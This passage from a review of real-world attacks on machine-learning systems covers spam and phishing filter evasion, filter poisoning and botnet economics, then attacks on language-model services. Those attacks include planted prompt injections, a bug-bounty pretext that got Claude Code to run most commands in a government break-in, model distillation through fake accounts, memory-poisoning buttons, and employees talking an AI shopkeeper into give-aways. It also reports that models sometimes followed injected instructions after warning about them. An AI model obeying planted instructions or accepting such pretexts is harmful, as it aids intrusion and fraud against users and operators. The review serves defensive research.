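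The admission rules deter some potential participants. Applicants to OpenAI's programme have to give their name, affiliation and experience, and both OpenAI and Anthropic require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses the company has already fixed, unless it gives permission to publish. These rules help keep dangerous methods private, but they give researchers who want to publish and attackers who want to remain anonymous a reason to stay away. Outsiders also cannot judge how much an unclaimed prize shows about a system's security unless the company reports how many people tried and for how long. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement does not include those figures.

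A contest's results can depend on whether a few skilled people enter. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several goals and models. Each of the four groups that covered the most goals came from a single entrant, and the largest worked on 21 goals and nine models. If that person had not entered, Gray Swan might have concluded that the agents shared fewer weaknesses.

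Human contests also leave out automated attackers with far more computing power. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people working together did better than an automated search. OpenAI has since reported the opposite for GPT-Red, a model it trained to carry out prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's contest, while people succeeded in only a small share.

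The comparison may favour GPT-Red. Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 only for the last part of the original contest, so if the human results come from that contest, people had less time to attack it than most of the other models. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red with as much computation as some of its largest training runs of the same kind, which few outside attackers could match. Even so, the result suggests that the best human entrants may not be the strongest attackers a system could face.

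## Attacks observed on spam, phishing and malware filters

Unlike contest entrants, spammers, phishers and malware authors decide for themselves what counts as success and when to stop. They have had more than twenty years to practise on machine-learning filters. Researchers seldom see them at work, so they have to infer the attackers' methods from the resulting messages and pages.

### How spam changed as filters improved

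Early spam had such predictable subject lines that mail programs could catch it by checking the header, according to Fawcett (2003) in *"In vivo" spam filtering*. When filters began scanning message bodies for telltale phrases, spammers broke up the words with punctuation or with HTML code that mail programs don't display. People could still read the words, but filters searching for exact strings missed them. Some filters then removed the extra characters before scanning and treated them as further evidence of spam.

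Statistical filters score ordinary words as well as suspicious ones, so spammers began padding their messages with common English words and nonsense, placed where the recipient would hardly notice them. Padding also made each copy different, which defeated filters that recognised known spam by a digital fingerprint of its text. Dalvi and colleagues modelled the same tactic a year later, but the spammer in their model chose words far more carefully than the many real spammers who used random dictionary words.

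Spammers can also put a message's text in an image, where a filter that scores words can't read it. Spammers on Facebook combined images with broken-up words and varied the channels they used. Facebook responded by looking at users' spam reports, signs of disguise and the sender's IP address. The address checks forced the spammers to send through other people's computers.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) traces the growth of large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, to shared blacklists of addresses that had sent spam. Email spammers responded to filters that examined content by writing software that made every message different, and by sending more messages.

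Spam also changed for reasons other than filters. In April 2003, a flood of spam advertised playing cards with pictures of wanted Iraqi officials. Filters could learn the words used in these messages, but Fawcett notes that few of those words were still useful for predicting spam a few months later. This natural drift in what spammers sold makes the effect of deliberate evasion harder to measure in old mail.

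Spammers also control how much they send, and this can change which filter is best. Fawcett cites a month of one person's mail in which spam made up between 32 and 90 per cent of each day's messages. Suppose filter A misses 10 per cent of spam and blocks 1 per cent of legitimate mail, while filter B misses 2 per cent of spam and blocks 2 per cent of legitimate mail. If a missed spam message counts as one point of harm and a blocked legitimate message as ten, then on a day with 32 per cent spam, A does about 10 points of harm per 100 messages and B about 14. On a day with 90 per cent spam, A still does about 10, but B does about 4.

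### False reports that retrain the filter

Spammers can try to evade any filter, but if a filter learns from its users, they can also try to manipulate its training data. User reports that a message is or isn't spam can serve as training labels, and anyone with an account can send them. An article on the website 150sec describes spammers first learning to get past filters and later manipulating the filters' training data.

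The naive Bayes filter in the earlier example gave the word "pills" a score of 3.0 because it was about 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Suppose the filter had learned this from 100,000 messages of each kind, with the word appearing in 2,000 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. A spammer opens some accounts, sends his own advertisements for pills to them and marks 1,900 as legitimate. After retraining, 2,000 of the 101,900 messages labelled legitimate contain the word, and its score falls almost to zero. The false reports make up less than 2 per cent of the legitimate training mail, but they make any later message containing the word more likely to pass the filter, including messages from rival spammers.

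The provider can make this attack harder by limiting how much each account counts. If each account can contribute only one report, the spammer needs 1,900 accounts instead of 19 that send 100 reports each. But the limit also applies to honest users who report many mistakes, so the filter takes longer to learn from them.

Padding can also poison a filter when users correctly report padded spam. The filter may learn to treat its innocent words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail that contains them. The spammer benefits only if the operator relaxes the filter to stop complaints, but the pressure to do so can be strong. According to Fawcett, an executive at the filtering company BrightMail held that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because people then have to check their spam folders.

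### One sale per 12 million messages

The harm a partly effective filter does to a spammer depends on his profit margins, which outsiders usually have to guess. Kanich and colleagues measured sales from spam by infiltrating Storm, a botnet whose operators sent instructions to hijacked computers through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the spam that passed through them, so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the advertised site.

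One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Two others tried to infect more computers by offering software for viewing an electronic postcard, and the table shows the larger of the two.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
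| Attempts to buy, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The copy of the pharmacy returned an error at checkout, so Kanich and colleagues counted an attempt to pay as a sale. The campaign made one sale per 12.4 million messages and would have earned $2,731.88 in 26 days. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5 per cent of Storm's activity, which suggests total sales of $7,000 a day over the whole period, or about $3.5 million a year if Storm sent pharmacy spam continuously. They warned against applying the figures to other campaigns. With only 28 sales, the true sales rate could be about a third lower or 40 per cent higher than the measured rate.

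These sales come to $7.86 per million messages. Pharmacies typically shared about half their revenue with whoever brought in the customer, leaving the spammer $3.93. Hiring someone to deliver a million messages cost a little under $80, about 20 times as much. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. The pharmacy and postcard campaigns targeted email domains in almost exactly the same proportions, and the pharmacy campaign used addresses that Storm had collected from infected computers.

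A partly effective filter can therefore put one spammer out of business and barely affect another. Anyone who had to pay $80 per million messages was already losing money. Suppose a botnet owner can send another million for 10 cents. Filters would have to cut his sales by a further 97 per cent to make those messages unprofitable. If they halved his sales, he could cheaply restore his income by sending twice as many messages.

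The spammer also has to pay for the botnet's software. Kanich and colleagues estimate that the labour costs about as much as two or three good programmers. His half of the $3.5 million in annual sales, $1.75 million, would easily cover that, but if better filters cut sales by 90 per cent, the remaining $175,000 might not. A filter can therefore end the business even when each extra message would still earn more than it cost to send.

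Better filters would have reduced Storm's income only if they protected the people who were still buying. Of the pharmacy spam sent to the researchers' test accounts, only 0.007 per cent reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail one. The campaign drew 10,522 visits. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, about 24,000 messages would have reached inboxes, and nearly half of the recipients would have had to click to produce that many visits. Most of the visitors probably had weaker filters, so further improvement at Gmail would have protected Gmail's users but hardly affected Storm's income.

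### A hundred phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs that phishers use the attacks described in research, which are optimised using a model's gradients. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident they could trace to such an attack. They then asked a security company for data from the phishing detector it was running for customers. The detector used deep learning to compare the appearance of pages.

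In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which fell close to its boundary between the two labels and went to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers attributed most of the failures to unpredictable natural changes. They examined a small subset of the remaining pages and published screenshots of 100 pages that they considered evasive.

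The phishers had used simple methods, such as blurring a company's logo or putting a pattern behind it. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that these techniques are decades old and still work against modern detectors. They found no evidence that the phishers had used gradients. But if the 100 pages had been a random sample of the 9,000, finding none optimised this way would be consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per cent, or 270 pages. The uncertainty is larger than that because the sample was not random and analysts may not recognise an optimised page.

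Other collections of real attacks contain similar tricks. On one phishing page that imitated Facebook, the attacker wrote the company's name in capitals and a different font. Some phishers leave out the logo. *TraceScope* (2026) found that detectors which rely on recognising a logo caught only about 0 to 12 per cent of such pages. The system it introduced, which also examines how a page behaves, caught 56 per cent. Some attackers in that study hosted their scams on Google Forms, so a filter that checked the reputation of a page's web address would have found a good one.

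Attackers can also keep the detector from seeing the harmful page through cloaking, in which a site shows its harmful content to intended victims and something else to suspected scanners. A more accurate model will not help if it receives the wrong page. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examines ten months of messages that got past every security layer at five companies. The researchers had to build a system that could overcome cloaking to study them. The collection includes only messages that recipients recognised and reported, so it probably leaves out the most convincing ones.

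A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* with two groups of 235 people. Each person judged 15 screenshots, about half of them legitimate. One group saw ordinary phishing pages, while the other saw pages altered in the lab and some of the 100 real evasive pages.

Three of the four laboratory alterations fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing did, and only added typing errors made the pages easier to spot. But people spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Phishers who use these simple tricks may therefore lose some victims, although those pages may have been easier to spot because their makers were careless in other ways. Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, so all the pages would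 probably fool more people in ordinary use.

### Whether simple methods are enough

Apruzzese and colleagues infer that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Their account of Facebook's spam detection helps explain why that method would seldom be a gradient attack. The system has four layers, which combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers block attacks that need many attempts. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the result depends on several layers and is delayed, a spammer may not know which part stopped him or whether machine learning was involved.

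An attacker in this position may learn more from experience than from calculation. In the MLSEC phishing challenge, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners needed just 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first, so query counts don't measure the attackers' time. Research papers seldom account for that time. A review of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 found only three that gave a cost in money, and none that counted human labour.

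The poster for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* quotes a comment that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious marks in common, not optimising an attack. Storm's operators had invested in this kind of software. This suggests that attackers spend money on variety because a filter that recognises one message can block every copy of it.

### Whether anyone would notice an optimised attack

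Analysts in the phishing study saw only pages that the detector was unsure about. A phisher who made the smallest change that worked would end up near the detector's decision boundary, so his page could appear in the sample. If he changed it further for a safety margin, the detector would confidently label it legitimate and no analyst would see it. The most successfully optimised pages would therefore be the least likely to appear in the sample.

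Even an expert might not be able to tell from such a page whether the attacker had optimised it. A phisher who blurs a logo once and gets lucky could produce the same page as one who writes a program to try 200 degrees of blur and keep the best. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for research on how to recognise optimised attacks afterwards. Earlier attempts would probably be more informative than the final page, since a long series of slightly different pages suggests a search.

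Attackers can also optimise without gradients. Lowd and Meek's spammer used only the filter's answers to find a disguise that altered the message nearly as little as possible. The main attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to decide which parts of a malware file to change, then tries many candidate changes and keeps the best. The paper suggests that a real attacker could run much the same search by choosing the candidates at random. Gradients make the search more efficient, and trying more candidates helps little beyond a certain point.

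The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is therefore easy to overinterpret. The case studies are reasonable evidence that gradient attacks were not a common cause of this detector's visible failures in July 2022. They provide much less evidence about attackers who generate variants automatically and test them, and Storm's software already generated variants automatically. Later papers that repeat the claim do not add independent observations. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

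### Whether retraining makes optimisation wasteful

Optimising an attack takes time, and the result may stop working when the model changes. Suppose a carefully tuned phishing page costs $1,000 to develop and earns $200 a day more than a crude one. Compared with using the crude page, the phisher gains $400 if the detector's next update makes the tuned page useless after seven days, but loses $800 if the update comes after one day.

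Support for this explanation comes mainly from research on network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in internet traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when the detector keeps changing, and criticises earlier reviews for ignoring how often modern models change. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* adds obstacles that apply even to a fixed model. An outside attacker cannot see the model's gradients, the system is not designed to answer the attacker's queries, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so they cannot each be changed freely. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

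These obstacles are smaller for spam and phishing. A spammer can open an account with the provider, see which of his messages reach the inbox, and repeat the test after every update. But blacklists can take effect quickly. Kanich and colleagues observed computers in the Storm botnet that were not on a major blacklist when first seen receiving instructions. Of those that were listed later, half were listed within an hour and a half. This limited how long each computer's address remained useful, however well the operators had written the messages.

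Retraining cannot be the whole explanation, because crude tricks such as blurred logos would have stopped working long ago if updates quickly closed every weakness. More plausibly, updates shift the exact boundary but leave broad weaknesses in place. A page tuned to sit just across the old boundary may fail after the next update, while a page without a logo still works against a detector that needs one. Frequent retraining would then push phishers towards simple methods without making those methods less effective.

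## Attacks observed on language-model services

People who attack language-model services have more varied aims than spammers and phishers, who mostly want to get a message or a page in front of a person. Some want answers that the developer trained the model to refuse, and others want to misuse a stranger's assistant, win a recommendation, copy the model or get a discount. Much of the evidence comes from companies that run these services or sell protection for them, so it depends on what those companies looked for and chose to publish.

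### Refused answers and stolen access

Piet and colleagues tested their detector on jailbreaks from 2023. These jailbreaks show which methods people tried, but not how many people used each one or whether the answers helped them.

Lee summarises a case in which one person used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into ten Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, covering 195 million identities, and Claude ran about three-quarters of the remote commands. To get Claude's help, the attacker said the work was for a bug bounty programme.

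That pretext took almost no effort to write, and it is hard for a model to reject because real security testers give the same explanation and the model usually can't check it. But a success rate can't be estimated from one success, since nobody knows how many other people tried the same pretext and were refused.

Other attackers want to use a model at someone else's expense. Lee also cites Pillar Security, a company that set up decoy model servers and recorded about 972 attack sessions a day for 40 days. Criminals sold this kind of access through a marketplace on Telegram and Discord. A decoy has no legitimate users, so Pillar did not have to distinguish attackers from customers. However, the count does not measure what share of ordinary traffic is malicious, and a few automated scanners could account for most of the sessions.

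### Instructions planted on web pages

Outsiders can count prompt injections on public web pages without a provider's help. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They checked 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches, but many were in tutorials, code samples and articles about the subject. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. These pages were on only 285 hosts.

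To study a wider range of injections, the team added 3,312 found through two search engines for internet-connected machines. The table sorts all 15,387 by apparent purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
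| Identify visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Very few of these people were trying to steal anything. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators planted 81 per cent of the injections on their own sites, and only 2 per cent were in comments or posts by users. Many operators wanted to stop AI companies from reusing their pages. Others wanted to catch programs posing as people, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Site owners who do this are attackers from the AI operator's point of view, though they probably think they are defending themselves.

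Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and reported the results in April 2026. It found pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and harmless guidance about what a summary should include. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. The purpose of an instruction is not always clear from its wording, since a demand for random numbers could be a joke, a protest against scraping or a test.

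These prompts probably come from far fewer people than the counts suggest. One wording appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of Khodayari and colleagues' total. On 1,017 hosts, injections appeared in an unusual field of the server's reply that browsers do not display. A single operator or program may be responsible for both. Another wording appeared on 1,463 pages across just two hosts.

The team found copies from a year earlier for some of the affected pages, and 66 per cent of those copies already contained an injection. This does not mean that most injections last a year, because the sample left out pages whose owners had removed the text before October 2025. When the team revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared.

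Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the prompts worked, by giving 13 models the pages containing 100 different prompts, in four formats, and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 3.9 per cent when the models received only the page's text, and 8 per cent for the smallest models in that format. Across all models, it was only 1.1 per cent when they received the page's code, perhaps because the code reveals that the text was hidden. But a fifth of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the code was too long for the model, so resistance does not fully explain the lower rate. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

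These rates are much lower than adaptive attackers achieved in the laboratory, where they could revise a prompt after seeing the response. The people who planted these prompts may never have learned whether they worked. The test also used models that could only write summaries, so it could not measure how often an agent with access to a bank account would make a payment.

### Attempts at theft through an assistant

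Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, nine were requests for a model's hidden instructions and four were requests for other secrets. Google also found few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

Security companies have found more serious attempts. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes pages containing instructions for agents to buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan or send $5,000 to the attacker's account. One page advertised "military glasses" at a false discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to get the ad past an automated reviewer. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten verified examples, some aimed at financial fraud or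 stealing API keys, which programs use like passwords to access a service.

These examples show that people have tried such attacks, but not that any succeeded. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which planted text had fooled a deployed advertisement checker. Because it had little information about which attacks worked, it rated severity by the attacker's goal. A page that instructs an agent to delete a database therefore gets the highest rating, even if no agent has followed the instruction.

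Attempted theft is rare, and the low chance of success explains this better than the cost of putting up a page. Few agents can spend money without asking, and those that can may never visit the page. If a page costs $10 a year and a success brings in $5,000, one success every 500 years would cover the cost. Google adds that attackers used to consider these methods exotic and difficult, and that AI systems often could not carry out a malicious action reliably even once an attacker controlled them.

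Searches of the public web also miss some attempts. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. A search for known English phrases misses instructions in other languages or in code, and the fake advertisement used encoded text and invisible characters to avoid this kind of search. A site can also show the planted text only to the agents it wants to attack. As with the phishing pages, the most careful attackers are the least likely to appear in the sample, so 13 is a minimum count.

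Google reported that detections in its malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 pages or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive it searched also varies in size from month to month, between about 2 and 3 billion pages. Unless Google allowed for this, part of the increase could come from searching more pages.

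### Favourable reviews and recommendations

Some attackers want only a favorable assessment from an AI system. By July 2025, according to press reports cited by Unit 42, scientists had hidden prompts in manuscripts to get positive peer reviews. The method works only if a reviewer gives the manuscript to a language model, which will read text that the reviewer cannot see. An author can add such a prompt in seconds, but his name is on the manuscript, so being caught could harm him much more than losing an anonymous account harms a spammer. The reports do not establish how many reviewers used a model or whether the hidden prompts changed any decisions.

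Job applicants have also tried prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections, spread across 23 hosts, that were written to promote a candidate to automated hiring systems. Another 502 contained instructions to give positive reviews, and 542 contained instructions for AI systems to cite a particular source.

Microsoft (2026) described an attack that exploits the ability of many assistants to save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. Companies put buttons on their pages that offer to summarise an article with AI. The button opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the article and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

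Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. All were real businesses rather than criminals. They could get the button code free from tools that advertised it as a way to increase traffic from language models. Companies that do this under their own names evidently expect little punishment, and some may consider it ordinary marketing.

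Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The count covers only links sent by email, so many more companies may use the buttons on their websites.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

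In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The requests mostly involved programming, software tool use and step-by-step reasoning. A single request could look harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of the same request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of which computer systems had sent the requests. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies in the industry had sometimes seen the same activity on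 their own services.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accused companies bought it from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Using a reseller makes copying cheaper, because the reseller can spread the cost of lost accounts over all its customers. It also makes the copying harder to count, because the reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not explain how it separated them.

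A better model gave MiniMax a new reason to send queries. When Anthropic released one during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Outsiders cannot check most of this account. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller version of a model, as Anthropic acknowledges, and AI companies often use it on their own models. Anthropic's complaint is that these companies used false accounts, broke its terms of service and evaded its regional restrictions.

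Anthropic could see the answers it sent but not how the companies used them. It claims their rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no measurement of how much Claude's answers improved any of the companies' models. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the case to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips, so its claim about the effect needs more independent support than its count of accounts does.

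### Bargains from an AI shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

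The customers were Anthropic employees, and they started testing the model as soon as they could talk to it. They persuaded it to issue discount codes, reduce prices it had already quoted and give away items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss. One employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. The model agreed this was a problem and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

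The same model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions to make harmful substances. Training it to refuse dangerous requests had not taught it to refuse bad deals, which look like ordinary customer service. Anthropic suspects training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a later phase with newer models and better tools. The AI shopkeeper could always see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as a manager. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. By the end of this phase, the shop seldom made a weekly loss.

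Anthropic credits this improvement more to the fixed procedures and research tools than to the manager. The manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many.

The shop was also less resistant to manipulation than the fall in discounts suggests. Anthropic had added no new defences, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Some switched to other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager, and the shopkeeper ended up announcing that a human employee was the new chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Wall Street Journal reporters also found ways to get things for free when Anthropic let them test the system.

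Anthropic could observe this case more completely than the others because it had the conversations, prices and the shop's accounts. But it did not publish the number of attempts, so the 80 per cent fall could reflect fewer requests as well as more refusals. The employees were also playing, with their employer's permission, whereas a real shop would attract people who cared more about the money.

### What attackers spend and gain

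The main costs and gains in these cases differ greatly.

| Aim | Attacker's main cost | Possible gain | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a break-in | An account and a false explanation | Stolen data | Failed attempts by other people |
| Theft through an agent | A web page | $5,000 in one attempt | Whether any agent paid |
| Recommendations | A free button | More customers | Clicks and changed recommendations |
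| Copying a model | Thousands of accounts and millions of queries | Training data for a rival model | How much the rival improved |
| Discounts | A few messages | Part or all of an item's price | Number of attempts |

Only the copying campaigns needed a large budget. At illustrative prices of one to ten cents per exchange and $5 per account, 16 million exchanges would cost $160,000 to $1.6 million, and replacing all 24,000 accounts would add $120,000. Even the higher total could be worthwhile for a company that would otherwise have to produce the same training data itself.

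In most of the other cases, the attacker spends so little that even a tiny chance of success can justify trying. This helps explain why so many of the methods are crude. A company that can install a free button has little reason to work out which wording is most effective, especially if it cannot see what the assistant saves.

### How automation changes the cost of probing

Automated agents help attackers most when an attack takes many attempts and the attacker can see the result of each. Suppose an attacker values her time at $50 an hour and takes two minutes to write and check an attempt, so each attempt costs her $1.67. If one in 1,000 succeeds, a success costs about $1,670 on average. An agent that does the same work for one cent per attempt reduces that to $10, so an attack worth $50 becomes profitable.

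The cost of accounts then matters much more. A 1 per cent chance of losing a $5 account adds an average of five cents to each attempt. This barely affects the person, whose attempts now cost $1.72 each. The agent's cost per attempt rises from one cent to six, and its average cost per success rises from $10 to $60, which makes the $50 attack unprofitable again. As automation makes attempts cheaper, defenders can rely less on the cost of an attacker's time and have more reason to find and close linked accounts. Resellers that sell cheap replacement accounts weaken this defence.

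Automation helps attackers less when they plant text on web pages, unless they have a copy of the agent to practise on. They can produce thousands of pages, but they still have to wait for an agent to visit.

Attackers are already using AI agents to attack computer networks. Lee cites an Anthropic report on a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which an AI system did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in only four to six times. The system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Using agents to probe other models for weaknesses would save labour in the same way.

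Google expects prompt injection to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because agents reduce attackers' costs and are becoming more valuable targets. A thief can gain more from an assistant that can make payments than from one that only summarises pages. Like OpenAI, Gavish does not expect a permanent solution (*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, 2026).

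### What providers' counts leave out

A provider can count only the attacks it detects. If it detects 20 per cent of 1,000 attacks in one year and 40 per cent of 1,000 in the next, its count doubles from 200 to 400, although the number of attacks has not changed. Repeating the same search at different times, as Google did, partly avoids this problem, but attackers may still learn to evade the search.

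Most of these reports also give no total to compare the attacks with. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would be 1.6 per cent of a billion or 0.016 per cent of 100 billion. Without the total and the period, an outsider cannot calculate how common distillation was or compare providers. Khodayari and colleagues' figure of eight pages per million is more useful because it is a rate, even though their search missed some kinds of injection.

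Lee writes that providers seldom release labelled records of attacks because doing so would reveal how many attacks got through, create legal risks and show attackers which behaviour the detectors recognise. Companies also have reasons to publicise some cases. Microsoft and Unit 42, for example, recommend their own security products alongside their findings. A company that publishes only its most striking cases may describe each one accurately and still give a misleading picture of the attacks as a whole.

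Providers could estimate how many attackers they miss by comparing their lists. Suppose one provider has identified 100 groups that copy models, another has identified 80, and 40 are on both lists. The first provider has found half of the groups on the second provider's list. If the two detect groups independently, the first has probably found about half of all groups, so there are about 200 in total. Together they have identified 140, which leaves about 60 unknown. The real number of unknown groups would probably be higher, because a group that hides well from one provider is likely to hide well from the other.

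Some figures and claims also change when others repeat them. Microsoft reported 50 prompts from 31 companies. Two days later, the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, put the number of companies at over 50. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three Chinese companies of violating corporate law, but Anthropic's announcement refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. A database built from such summaries can therefore contain errors absent from the original reports.

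## What practitioners and reviews of reported cases say

Few organisations that use machine learning publish anything about attacks on their models, so researchers have surveyed and interviewed staff at these organisations about the attacks they have noticed and the defences they have prepared.

### What staff had noticed by 2022

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models. One security analyst was mainly worried about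 phishing and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose the altered inputs that most researchers were studying. Kumar and colleagues suggest that organisations chose poisoning because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. Some organisations also assumed that the makers of well-known software libraries, or their machine-learning service providers, had already dealt with the problem.

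Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and did not pay them. In an anonymous questionnaire, they asked whether anyone had ever got round the respondent's AI systems, and if so, how. They also asked how relevant various attacks were, including an invented one in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated the invented attack as much less relevant than the real ones, though a few were very concerned about it.

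Twenty-four people (17.3 per cent of the sample) said that someone had got round their systems. Only five of them (3.6 per cent) described an attack on machine learning. Nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described other security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Even the five cases are doubtful. Two concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. Another involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The clearest case of poisoning came from inside the business, where a partner's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them.

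The count also left out some attacks. One respondent had seen users test comments to learn which ones triggered a spam filter, then share the results. The respondent mentioned this probing only later, when asked whether attackers could tell which records were in the training data.

### How much outsiders can reach

Many respondents who dismissed an attack said that outsiders could not access the data or the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this was. Between April and July 2023, it surveyed 271 practitioners, recruited in much the same way, and asked each to describe one project. It excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results mostly describe companies that build or adapt their own models.

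About a third of respondents let outsiders both query the model and see its outputs, while a quarter gave outsiders no access to the model, its outputs or any data. Only 4.1 per cent gave the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, in which the attacker has the model's parameters. The table compares the number of queries an outsider could send with the number needed for attacks in research papers.

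| Queries | Systems that allow this many (%) | Papers on black-box evasion | Papers on copying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | – | – |
| Under 100 | 16 | 2 | 5 |
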